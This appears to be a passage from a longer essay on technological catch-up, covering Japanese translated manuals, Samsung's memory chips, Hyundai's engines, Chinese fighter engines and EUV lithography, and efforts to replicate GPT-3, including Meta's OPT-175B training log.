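Learning from foreign books was slow when Japan built its first cotton spinning mill. The local lord's technical adviser read Dutch but not English, so somebody spent a year translating an English book on cotton spinning into Dutch for him. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired him. Later mills ran training schools for their workers, with textbooks that were mostly translations of the catalogues and instructions of Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machines. The workers running the machines needed translations because they could not read English,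 although a few Japanese could.

### Which Japanese industries gained

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues had to work out which industries could learn most from the Industrial Revolution. They took 460 English-language books, mostly from the nineteenth century's middle decades, on industries from cotton spinning to charcoal burning. They then compared the vocabulary with that of British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. The score for industry $i$ is

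$$\text{relevance}_i = \frac{B \cdot M_i}{\lVert B \rVert\,\lVert M_i \rVert}$$

where $B$ lists how often each word or two-word phrase occurs in the patents, giving less weight to terms that are common everywhere, and $M_i$ does the same for the industry's manuals. The score is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the two have no words in common. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead lowest, at 0.007. The score ignores which books the Japanese actually translated, because translators may have favoured industries that were already doing well.

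Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. Their productivity, which Juhász and colleagues inferred from trade flows, grew 1.2 points a year faster. In the other 36 countries and colonies, exports from high-scoring industries grew more slowly on average. High-scoring industries did significantly better in places that spoke one of the four main technical languages than in the rest, which Juhász and colleagues count as further support. But their coefficients add up to an export advantage of less than one point a year in those places, far below Japan's 12. They suggest that Japan, as a late starter, had more to learn from British patents.

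The timing supports their argument. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in high-scoring Japanese industries than in others. The relationship reversed around 1890, when the books had become plentiful, and was clearly positive by 1895. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and changed its government in 1868, so neither event alone explains an improvement that came so late.

However, training explains the timing about as well as translation does. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied 9,506 person-years of work, and sent students and officials abroad. One purchasing agent said Japan should import "a live machine", meaning an instructor, with each dead one. The share of boys in school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890. Students who learned engineering from a Scottish professor in the 1870s could well have been running factories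 by the 1890s. Juhász and colleagues argue that industrialisation requires books in one's own language, but that books alone are not enough. The Japanese record is good evidence that the books helped, but it can't show that they were necessary, because books, teachers and schools all arrived within about twenty years.

China is evidence that technical books are not sufficient. Its libraries held about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them translated from Russian. Yet income per head was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, which Juhász and colleagues blame on Mao's policies. South Korea, which had fewer than 100 technical books in Korean in 1950, also expanded technical publishing after Park Chung Hee took power in 1961. Park, who had studied in Japan and admired the Meiji reformers, led a government that founded an institute to find,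 import and adapt technologies that companies wanted. The number of researchers in state institutes grew from 2,135 in 1965 to 5,628 in 1970.

### Samsung's first memory chip

Samsung entered the chip business in 1974 by buying a local company, Korea Semiconductor. In 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to compete with American and Japanese companies in DRAMs, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Kwon Oh-hyun, who later led one of Samsung's chip projects, recalled in Asia Economy's *DRAM Top Contributor Kwon Oh-hyun* that the idea had seemed like nonsense.

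The large DRAM makers refused to license their technology. Samsung bought the design of a 64K chip, which stores about 64,000 bits, from Micron, then a small American company. It bought manufacturing know-how from another American firm, Zytrex. The Micron design cost "a few million dollars", according to *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history. With it, Samsung's engineers knew what to put on the chip, but they still had to learn how to make it in quantity without too many defects.

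Samsung recruited Korean engineers who had earned doctorates in the United States and worked for American chip makers. Some joined a laboratory it opened in Silicon Valley, and others joined its plant at Giheung, south of Seoul. Samsung's engineers in Korea could therefore question colleagues who had designed memory chips, whereas the Soviet bomber designers could never question Boeing's staff. Korea had also begun to train its own specialists. In 1975, Kim Choong-Ki, who had worked for the American chip maker Fairchild, set up a semiconductor laboratory at a new graduate school in Seoul. According to StatNano (2022), Frederick Terman, the American engineer advising the school, wanted it to serve Korean industry rather than add to basic knowledge.

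Samsung produced its first 64K samples in December 1983, ten months after Lee's decision. Okuyama, in *半導体の歴史*, a Japanese history of semiconductors, reports that Lee had set March 1984 as the deadline for completing the first production line. According to Asia Economy's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*, Samsung built the plant in six months, when two to three years was normal. As with the Soviet engine makers, though, the short copying time doesn't include the years of preparation, in this case the nine years Samsung had already spent making simpler chips.

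Engineers went on learning after production started. Chung (2001) estimated how quickly the share of working chips rose with experience, and found a learning rate of 17 percent for Korean 64K chips and 9 percent for the next generation, the 256K. A learning rate usually means the improvement with each doubling of total output. Chung's first attempt, which used prices instead, gave implausible results, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

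### From four years behind to first

The table shows how far Samsung was behind the leader when it produced its first working chip of each generation.

| Generation | Samsung's first working chip | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | December 1983 | About 4 years |
| 256K | October 1984 | 2 to 3 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | 1988 | 6 months |
| 16M | About 1989 | Less than a year |
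| 64M | 1992 | None; Samsung was first |

The figures for the 1M and 4M chips come from a 2009 blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor*. It gives a two-year lag for the 256K chip, while *FAB / VOL. II* gives three. The claim that Samsung developed the first 64M chip comes from Kim's *Next 40 Years, Driving Technological Leap Forward*. None of these is a strong source, but Shin's *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (2015) dates the first American and Japanese 64K chips to about 1979, which confirms the initial four-year lag. Shin also reports that the earlier leaders took three years to go from a working 16M chip to mass production. Samsung took two and reached mass production first, in 1991, so its working chip was at most a year behind theirs.

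Korea's catch-up shows in sales, which are harder to exaggerate than laboratory firsts. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, nine years after its first 64K samples, and Korea overtook Japan in memory chips as a whole in 1999. Apart from a dip around 2001, Korea was still the largest producer when Shin wrote.

### Why product generations helped

In steel, the leader may be stuck with old furnaces for decades, and a latecomer can overtake it in one step by building the newest type. Shin points out that latecomers in memory chips lack this advantage. A new generation of chips appears every three or four years, and all producers then have to replace much of their equipment. Each generation does give latecomers another chance, and engineers who have just struggled with one generation bring that experience to the next.

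Japanese companies caught up with American chipmakers by developing two generations of memory chip at once. They had spent the early 1970s trying to match the American 1K chip, only to find the Americans selling a 4K, and the same happened with the 4K and the 16K. From 1976 they worked on the 16K and 64K together, and in 1979 they had a 64K chip at nearly the same time as the Americans. They also concentrated on making chips well rather than designing new ones. When Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips from six suppliers in 1980, those from the best American firm had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one. A decade later, Samsung also overlapped generations, developing its 4M and 16M chips almost simultaneously.

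A shorter lag also brings in more revenue to fund further catching up. ETRI, a Korean government laboratory, says each generation of chips sells for five or six years. A company that arrives four years late has only a year or two of sales left, when prices are lowest, while one that arrives a year late has four or five. Until the lag shortens, someone has to cover the company's losses. The three Korean chip makers put more than $4 billion into production equipment between 1983 and 1989, and from 1988 to 1992 they spent over half of their chip revenue on capital investment. They could afford this because they belonged to *chaebol*, large family-controlled groups with many other businesses.

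Korean chipmakers were also lucky. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan kept DRAM prices high, so Korean companies could undercut their Japanese competitors and still make a profit. They could also buy the machines they needed from foreign suppliers. In 1989, Korea imported 97 percent of its chipmaking equipment and 90 percent of the materials. Chinese memory makers today can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. In TrendForce's *HBM Expert Says Korea–China Memory Gap Exceeds 5 Years* (2026), the Korean professor and industry veteran Shim Dae-yong says Chinese memory makers are more than five years behind Korean ones and thinks the gap may be growing.

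### Hyundai's cars and engines

Hyundai Motor started in 1968 by assembling cars from kits supplied by Ford. In 1973 it decided to build its own model, which became the Pony. Hyundai Motor Group recalls that it was hard then even to find out what steps developing a car involved. Hyundai bought the body design from Italdesign in Italy, licensed the engine, gearbox and rear axle from Mitsubishi in Japan, and hired George Turnbull, a former British Leyland executive. According to Asia Economy's *Hyundai Pony Opens the 'My Car Era'*, the foreign advisers supplied only fragments of information, such as which company made the best conveyor belts, and Hyundai's engineers had to compare suppliers and decide for themselves. The Pony went into production in December 1975, after 27 months.

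Hyundai took much longer to develop its own engine. Shin Hyun-dong, who had led the Pony project, argued for one in 1983, and the result, the Alpha, reached customers in 1991. Its designer told Torque about five years of countless failures, obstruction by Mitsubishi and opposition within Hyundai. The Korean management scholar Linsu Kim counted more than 300 test engines. Hyundai had already been building Mitsubishi engines under licence for years, so its staff knew how to make the parts, but they had not learned how to choose the dimensions or what to change when a prototype broke.

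In *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning* (1998), Linsu Kim uses Hyundai to extend Cohen and Levinthal's theory. He argues that absorptive capacity depends on how hard people work at learning as well as on what they already know. Hyundai's managers deliberately raised the effort by setting goals and deadlines that their staff could not meet by working as usual, so each project began as a crisis. Lee's deadline for the 64K line had the same effect at Samsung, as did Stalin's two-year limit at Tupolev's bureau, where the penalties were harsher.

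This is plausible, but Kim chose a company that succeeded. Many managers set impossible deadlines and miss them. Hyundai had money, a licensed engine to study and engineers who could learn from failures. Without those, a crisis would probably have taught its staff little.

Hyundai took 23 years to go from assembling Ford kits to building its own engine, and Samsung took 18 to go from buying Korea Semiconductor to leading the world in DRAMs. Engines change slowly, so Hyundai's competitors had decades of experience that was still useful, whereas much of what a chip maker knew about the 64K DRAM was obsolete within ten years. Mitsubishi also had a continuing reason to keep Hyundai as a paying customer, while Micron had sold Samsung one design that was about to go out of date.

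### What the state's help achieved

Between 1973 and 1979 Park's government directed cheap credit and other support to heavy industries, including steel, chemicals, shipbuilding, machinery and electronics. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries grew significantly more and became stronger exporters relative to other countries. Industries that bought their products also benefited. According to an earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the effects persisted after 1979, when Park's assassination led the government to cut back the support.

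Lane's comparison measures the effect of the whole package. It can't show how much came from new know-how and how much from cheap loans, or whether Korea could have spent the money better elsewhere. *Technology Adoption and Late Industrialization*, by the economists Jaedo Choi and Younghun Shim, measures the effect of know-how more directly, using Korean firms' contracts with foreign companies for blueprints, training and technical advice. Like Giorcelli in Italy, Choi and Shim compared firms that received the technology with firms that missed out, in this case because the foreign partner pulled out of an agreed contract. The recipients became more productive and sold more, and so did other firms near them.

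Every firm in the comparison was able to find a foreign partner and negotiate a contract, so the result applies to recipients that already had some absorptive capacity.

### The dispute over causes

Economists have argued since the 1980s about why South Korea grew so fast. Alice Amsden, in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), credited the state. The government gave selected companies subsidies, protection and cheap credit, and distorted prices to make new industries profitable. In return it demanded results, especially exports, and withdrew support from companies that failed to deliver. Export targets were a good test because foreign customers had no reason to buy bad products out of loyalty.

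In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young calculated how much of Korea's growth between 1966 and 1990 came from having more workers, better-educated workers, and more machines and buildings. Outside agriculture, output grew by about 10.3 percent a year, while total factor productivity grew by only 1.7 percent. By this estimate, roughly five sixths of the growth came from investment and extra labour, leaving little to be explained by good policy or learning.

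Kim and the economist Keun Lee consider firms' own learning the most important factor in catch-up. Lee (2012) argues that firms' lack of technological capability is the most serious problem in developing countries and the reason so many of them stop growing at middle incomes. On this view, subsidies help only if companies use them to learn.

Young's arithmetic doesn't contradict Kim or Lee as much as it seems to. It measures how much inputs grew alongside output, but doesn't explain why companies kept investing. Samsung's spending on chip plants counts as capital in Young's method, yet the plants would have been worthless if the engineers had not learned to run them. Companies invest heavily for decades only if the investment stays profitable, and in Korea that depended on learning. Still, Young's figures rule out the idea that Korea grew mainly by getting more out of the same inputs. Samsung's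 rise was also not typical of the economy. S. Kim, of the Sussex European Institute, noted that Korean companies had reached the frontier in only a narrow range of chips, while the country's system of research and innovation remained relatively poor.

The effects of state help and learning are harder to separate, because the government supported the companies that were learning fastest. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) stresses that the government gave benefits to several companies in the same market, so they had to compete as well as lobby. The paper also notes that Korean companies concentrated on fields such as electronics, where technology dates quickly. Keun Lee recommends such fields to latecomers because the leader's old knowledge loses its value sooner, but Cohen and Levinthal expected fast-moving fields to be especially hard to learn. Both can be right, because only latecomers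 that can already follow a fast-moving field can enter it and benefit.

### Licence buyers that stayed behind

Like the countries in Abramovitz's sample, Japan and Korea both succeeded. Shin admits that scholars in his tradition can say little about failed attempts except that the right institutions did not appear. In the 1960s and 1970s, American companies moved chip assembly to several Asian countries. Korea started with the same low-wage work, using only imported technology and materials. Shin calls this an enclave because it had no links to local industry, and says the same happened in other developing countries. Malaysia and the Philippines assembled chips for decades without developing a company comparable to Samsung.

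Malaysia's national car company, Proton, is the closest comparison with Hyundai because it also learned from Mitsubishi. Proton was founded in 1983 with Mitsubishi as a shareholder, and its first car, in 1985, was an adapted Mitsubishi. It launched its own engine in 2004 with help from Lotus, a British firm it had bought. That took 21 years, slightly less time than Hyundai needed. But Proton sold mostly to Malaysians, behind high tariffs, and it lost customers to foreign brands when the market opened. In 2017 the Chinese carmaker Geely bought 49.9 percent of it. Hyundai also had a protected home market, but it began selling its Excel in the United States in 1986, and by 1990 it could build more than a million cars a year, according to Hyundai Motor Group (2023). Malaysia's home market was too small to support production on that scale.

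## Chinese jet engines and lithography machines

China spent about twice as long learning to build modern fighter engines as Hyundai spent on car engines. In the 1970s it first got access to Rolls-Royce turbofans, the kind of jet engine that modern fighters use. The first production fighter with China's most advanced engine flew in December 2025. In between, China had plenty of money, purchased examples, foreign teachers and a great deal of stolen data. It has had much the same help with the machines that print advanced chips, and that gap has also closed slowly.

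### Engines that wore out

A turbofan burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas spins a turbine on its way out. Hotter gas gives more thrust. In a modern fighter engine, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, so internal cooling channels and heat-resistant coatings protect them. Metal under load at high temperature tends to fail along the boundaries between its crystals, so engine makers cast each blade as a single crystal. As with the British Nene, engineers cannot learn from chemical analysis how to make such a blade last. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet*, Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College called this metallurgy a "bottleneck" for Chinese fighters.

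China built working jet engines, but they needed frequent overhauls. In 2004 China broke a licence agreement for the Russian Su-27 fighter to build its own version, the J-11. According to Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27. Cheung (2011) noted that China had claimed a few years earlier to have mastered its WS-10 engine, but had not begun series production and was importing Russian engines.

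The J-20 stealth fighter, which China began developing in the late 1990s, needed a better engine. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. An engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 an anonymous source said that engineers had still not found the main cause of the programme's problems. The J-20 prototypes flew with Russian engines. The aircraft entered service in 2017 with an older Chinese engine, but three of the four J-20s that performed at an air show the next year had Russian ones.

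The WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, is now in production. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, which relays Military Watch Magazine, a J-20 first flew with one WS-15 in January 2022 and with two in June 2023. The first series-built aircraft followed on 27 December 2025. The main late obstacle was maintaining the quality of the single-crystal blades and turbine discs in mass production. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* puts the engine's maximum thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the American F-22's engine and 191 for the newer F-35's.

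The F-22 became operational in 2005, so China was about twenty years behind in fielding a comparable engine. The lag is somewhat shorter on thrust alone, because the WS-15 falls between the engines of the F-22 and the F-35. But these are press figures, and thrust doesn't measure how long an engine runs between overhauls, which was the weakness of the WS-15's predecessor. Engines also remain the weak point of China's newest fighter designs, according to 19FortyFive's *China's 6th Generation 'NGAD' Stealth Fighters Have an Engine Problem*, although an executive of the American engine maker GE Aerospace says in the article that China is catching up fast.

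### The argument from complexity

Gilli and Gilli examined why China had benefited so little from extensive help. They argue that an imitator needs both an industry capable of using the leader's designs and access to the leader's know-how. Both were fairly easy for an industrial country to obtain around 1900, but weapons have since become so complex that both are now hard to obtain. This difficulty has outweighed what imitators gained from globalisation and the internet.

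As evidence they write that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. These counts can't all be on the same basis, since Tupolev's technicians had already processed some 105,000 parts from a B-29 in 1945. Measured from the B-29, the number of parts has only about tripled. However, each part can interfere with others. With $n$ parts there are

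$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might clash, so three times as many parts make nine times as many pairs. Software has grown much faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

Tolerances have also tightened. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch from a stealth aircraft's skin can make it visible to radar. Such precision requires specialised equipment. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to reproduce them. Gilli and Gilli add that no individual now knows enough to carry the technology to another country. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

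The main test compares two imitators. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and the head of its navy had obstructed research on turbines. Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years, partly because it could draw on Krupp's steelmaking and a strong chemical industry. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

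China had far more help with the J-20. Hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. According to The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets*, Su Bin admitted conspiring to steal American military aircraft data, though people in the Pentagon and the aviation industry still dispute how much the J-20 owes to that data. The J-20 took about twenty years to enter service, as long as the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it the inferior aircraft.

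Gilli and Gilli also argue that China saved little money. They cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those figures give a saving of 16 to 30 percent. The price of each aircraft is a poor measure of what copying saves, because copying mainly reduces development costs, and the price also depends on wages and the number built.

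Their better evidence comes from the leader, the United States. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion. Some of that would have paid for tooling and suppliers rather than for recovering lost knowledge. Lost knowledge was more clearly the problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in American nuclear warheads. By the time the United States needed more of it, few records remained and almost all the experienced staff had left. Relearning how to make it took ten years and over $90 million.

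### Replies, and Chinese progress since 2019

Germany's quicker success may reflect its stronger start as much as the simplicity of battleships. Gilli and Gilli say Germany and China both started with fairly low absorptive capacity. That may be true of German battleships, but Germany was one of the world's leading industrial powers in 1906, whereas China's experience of producing fighters was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

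Robert Farley, in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), pointed to export controls and intellectual property law as other barriers. They keep China from buying parts of the industrial base it needs, and would do so even if weapons were simpler. He also thought Gilli and Gilli had neglected the arms trade, in which a willing seller passes on technology. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a modern fighter allows so little error that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. That explains why the last stage of development is slow, but doesn't rule out Farley's explanation. China also had a willing seller in Russia and still struggled with engines, which somewhat supports the view that complexity is the barrier.

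Copying has worked well for China with less demanding equipment. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology. The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) says the KJ-600 radar aircraft resembles the American E-2 Hawkeye even in its tail, where only one of the two inner fins has a moving rudder. But the article also says that two new Chinese combat aircraft, revealed at the end of 2024, should end the idea that the industry only copies.

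Gilli and Gilli quoted specialists who thought China was unlikely to narrow the engine gap soon. That looks too pessimistic, since the WS-15 was in production less than seven years later. Gilli and Gilli's own claim, that China couldn't catch up in a fraction of the leader's time and at a fraction of the cost, didn't rule out eventual success and has held up well. In the Nelson-Phelps model, China had a low but positive catch-up rate. It also helped that a fighter engine is still useful if it arrives twenty years late, unlike a memory chip.

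### What an EUV machine does

Lithography machines print circuits on chips, working rather like slide projectors. Light carries a pattern from a template, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the most advanced of them use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

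EUV light is difficult to make and steer. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma of about 200,000 °C that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. According to kdwalmsley in *Chip Wars Update*, a newsletter on Chinese business, if one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bumps would be a millimetre tall. A finished machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million.

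ASML could not have built its EUV lithography machine alone. Cymer in the United States and the German laser maker Trumpf worked with ASML on the light source for twenty years, and Carl Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, each of which takes months. The machine uses parts from more than 800 suppliers, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Chipmakers also need masks, protective films for the masks and light-sensitive coatings that work with EUV light. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* points out that Nikon and Canon, which long dominated lithography, never produced a commercial EUV machine.

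### China's prototype

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The account rests mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project.

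Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the lithography machine. China had been recruiting semiconductor experts abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The two people said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The project also bought parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components while a camera over each desk records how they do it. The recordings are an attempt to document tacit knowledge as people acquire it. None of the laser builders in Collins's study had such a record.

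The prototype generates EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team could not make it as compact as ASML's machine and enlarged it to get more power. Its main weakness is its optics, because the project has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

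*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still not produced any chips by August 2026. That autumn a separate Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source of just over 15 watts without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* explains that the company seems to measure the power at the plasma, before any mirror has collected the light, which gives a higher figure than measuring it further along the light's path.

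| Milestone | ASML and its suppliers | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 |
| Light source of about 10 to 15 watts | 2007 to 2012 | 2026, on a more flattering measure |
| Light source for commercial production | 250 watts, 2018 | 2029 to 2031, according to Langdao Silex |
| Working chips from the prototype | | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 (insiders) |
| First commercial chips | 2019 | No firm date |

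The backward-looking lag is 24 years for the prototype and at least 14 for the light source. China will probably make the same progress faster than ASML did, because it knows that EUV works and which approach succeeded, but its announcements are weak evidence of how much faster. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says that China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago and that he has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. He suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

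### Why drawings and people were not enough

Slow tests limit how quickly engineers can learn. To find out whether a turbine blade lasts 400 hours, they have to run it for about that long under realistic conditions, and start again if they change the alloy or the casting. The WS-15 took almost four years to get from its first flight in a J-20 to a series-built aircraft. Each new attempt at an EUV mirror takes months before it is ready to test. More staff can run more tests at once, but they can't shorten a test whose result they need before choosing the next one.

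Complexity makes this worse because nearly everything has to work at once. Suppose a machine has 100,000 parts, stops if any one of them fails, and each part independently has a probability $f$ of failing on a given day. The chance of a full day's work is

$$(1-f)^{100{,}000}$$

If each part has a one in a million chance of failing on a given day, the machine works on 90 percent of days. If the chance is one in 100,000, it works on only 37 percent, and at one in 10,000 it almost never works. Real machines fail less often than this because they have backups and many parts that don't matter much. Still, a laggard can make nearly all the parts to an excellent standard and have a machine that is useless to chipmakers, who need it to run day and night.

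The former ASML engineers also bring only ASML's know-how. They can specify what a mirror must do, but only Zeiss's staff know how to make one. Britain's Los Alamos veterans had the same problem with bomb components. To copy an EUV machine fully, China would need people from dozens of specialised companies or have to repeat those companies' work. Samsung avoided this problem in the 1980s by buying nearly all its equipment abroad.

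### How soon a laggard could make its own AI chips

China already makes fairly advanced chips without EUV. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, uses imported DUV machines to print fine layers in several passes, each adding part of the pattern. Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* reports that SMIC was making a 7-nanometre-class phone processor by 2023 and has since come close to the density of 5-nanometre chips. These labels are names for generations of technology, not measurements of the chip. Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC are moving to 2 nanometres.

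Three DUV passes cost about as much as one EUV pass, according to the lithography expert Chris Mack, and EUV is cheaper when four or more DUV passes are needed. Every pass must also line up with the ones before it, so defects accumulate. Designers can leave more space between features, but then fewer chips fit on a wafer. China can therefore produce AI chips that are some years behind the frontier, but it gets fewer working chips for its money. Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions* reports that Yao Shunyu, an AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, thinks a Chinese firm could lead the world in AI within three to five years, but names production capacity, including lithography machines, among the main bottlenecks.

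ASML's record gives a rough estimate of when commercial production of chips with Chinese EUV machines could start. ASML's early machines were exposing wafers with an 11-watt source in 2012, and the first commercial chips followed seven years later. If China gets its first working chips in 2030 and then takes as long, commercial production would start in 2037. If it takes 70 percent of ASML's time, the average for imitators in the study by Mansfield and colleagues, production would start in 2035. Ahn is slightly more pessimistic and considers a Chinese machine for high-volume production unlikely within the next decade. Kdwalmsley says analysts now expect mass production around 2030, but Reuters' sources gave that date for working chips from the prototype. Production could start before 2035 if China has made more progress on mirrors than is publicly known.

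Most other laggards would need longer, because China can fall back on the DUV machines it has already imported. It could not easily replace those machines either. James reports that Chinese manufacturers make about five DUV machines a year, while ASML makes 130.

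## Reproducing GPT-3 and the first reasoning models

AI developers can usually find out within a few months whether a new method works, while engineers may need years to test a jet engine. This fast feedback is one reason laggards have matched several important AI results quickly, even when the leader kept part of the method secret.

Most of these results are language models, programs that predict text. A model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, computers feed it text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it predicts the next word better. Training needs hundreds or thousands of specialised chips called GPUs, and developers call the amount of computation "compute".

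### Who could build another GPT-3

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could often do a new task when given a few examples. The paper described the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or its training software.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traced how models similar to GPT-3 spread. DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first team to claim success in an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 was at Meta, which released OPT-175B 23 months after the paper. Both intervals understate the lag because, by Cottier's estimate, OpenAI had held its paper back for about four months.

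| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The costs are Cottier's estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mostly because Meta trained later, on newer GPUs that could be up to six times as efficient.

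By September 2022 companies in South Korea, Israel, China and the United States had also trained models on GPT-3's scale. Cottier was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly trained one alone. The main obstacle was compute, which cost roughly 16 times as much as salaries, followed by the need for experienced staff. A larger budget could partly make up for inexperience. With $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could afford enough mistakes to succeed. These are rough estimates, and Cottier says many of his conclusions rest partly on intuition.

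The independent group EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 with free compute from a cloud company. Its largest model, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters and performed worse than GPT-3. EleutherAI had the published GPT-3 paper, but the paper alone was not enough to replicate the model.

Meta's success is also doubtful. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reported that Meta's model roughly matched GPT-3 on most standard tests when given no examples, but fell behind when given a few, which had been GPT-3's speciality. After other researchers said OPT was much worse in practice, Cottier wrote that he probably should not have classed it as a successful replication. The figure of 23 months may therefore understate how long a team trying to copy GPT-3 would need to reproduce it fully.

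### What Meta's training log recorded

Meta also published a 114-page logbook kept by the engineers who trained OPT-175B. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains that the company wanted others to build on its work and to see how much human effort such a training run takes.

The team had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes on the logbook, a bug in the code that split the model across GPUs wasted some early runs. The engineers also abandoned one full-scale attempt and started again with different settings. Settings that worked on a small model did not always work on a large one, and the team did not have enough GPU time to try many on the large one.

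Hardware kept failing during the final run. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts in two months, an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and over 100 machines taken out of service. Each restart sent the run back to the last saved copy of the model.

Even when the hardware worked, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, sometimes shot up instead of falling. The engineers found they could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. They also tried a different method of adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back. The team had largely copied GPT-3's published settings but still had to make these decisions during training.

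In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood estimates that the run made progress only 52 to 59 percent of the time between November 2021 and January 2022. He assumes the GPUs always worked at the highest speed Meta reported, so the true share was probably higher. The logbook lists the cost of idle machines as $2,500 an hour. If that covers the whole cluster, the lost time cost up to about $1.8 million, roughly as much as Cottier's estimate for the entire final run.

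After Meta published its logbook, much of this experience became codified knowledge, and later teams turned some of it into software. A talk by sam.onl (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 405B, which trained on 16,000 GPUs, had 419 failures in 54 days. Llama 3 had about a quarter as many interruptions per GPU as OPT, and software recovered automatically from 99 percent of Llama 3's failures.

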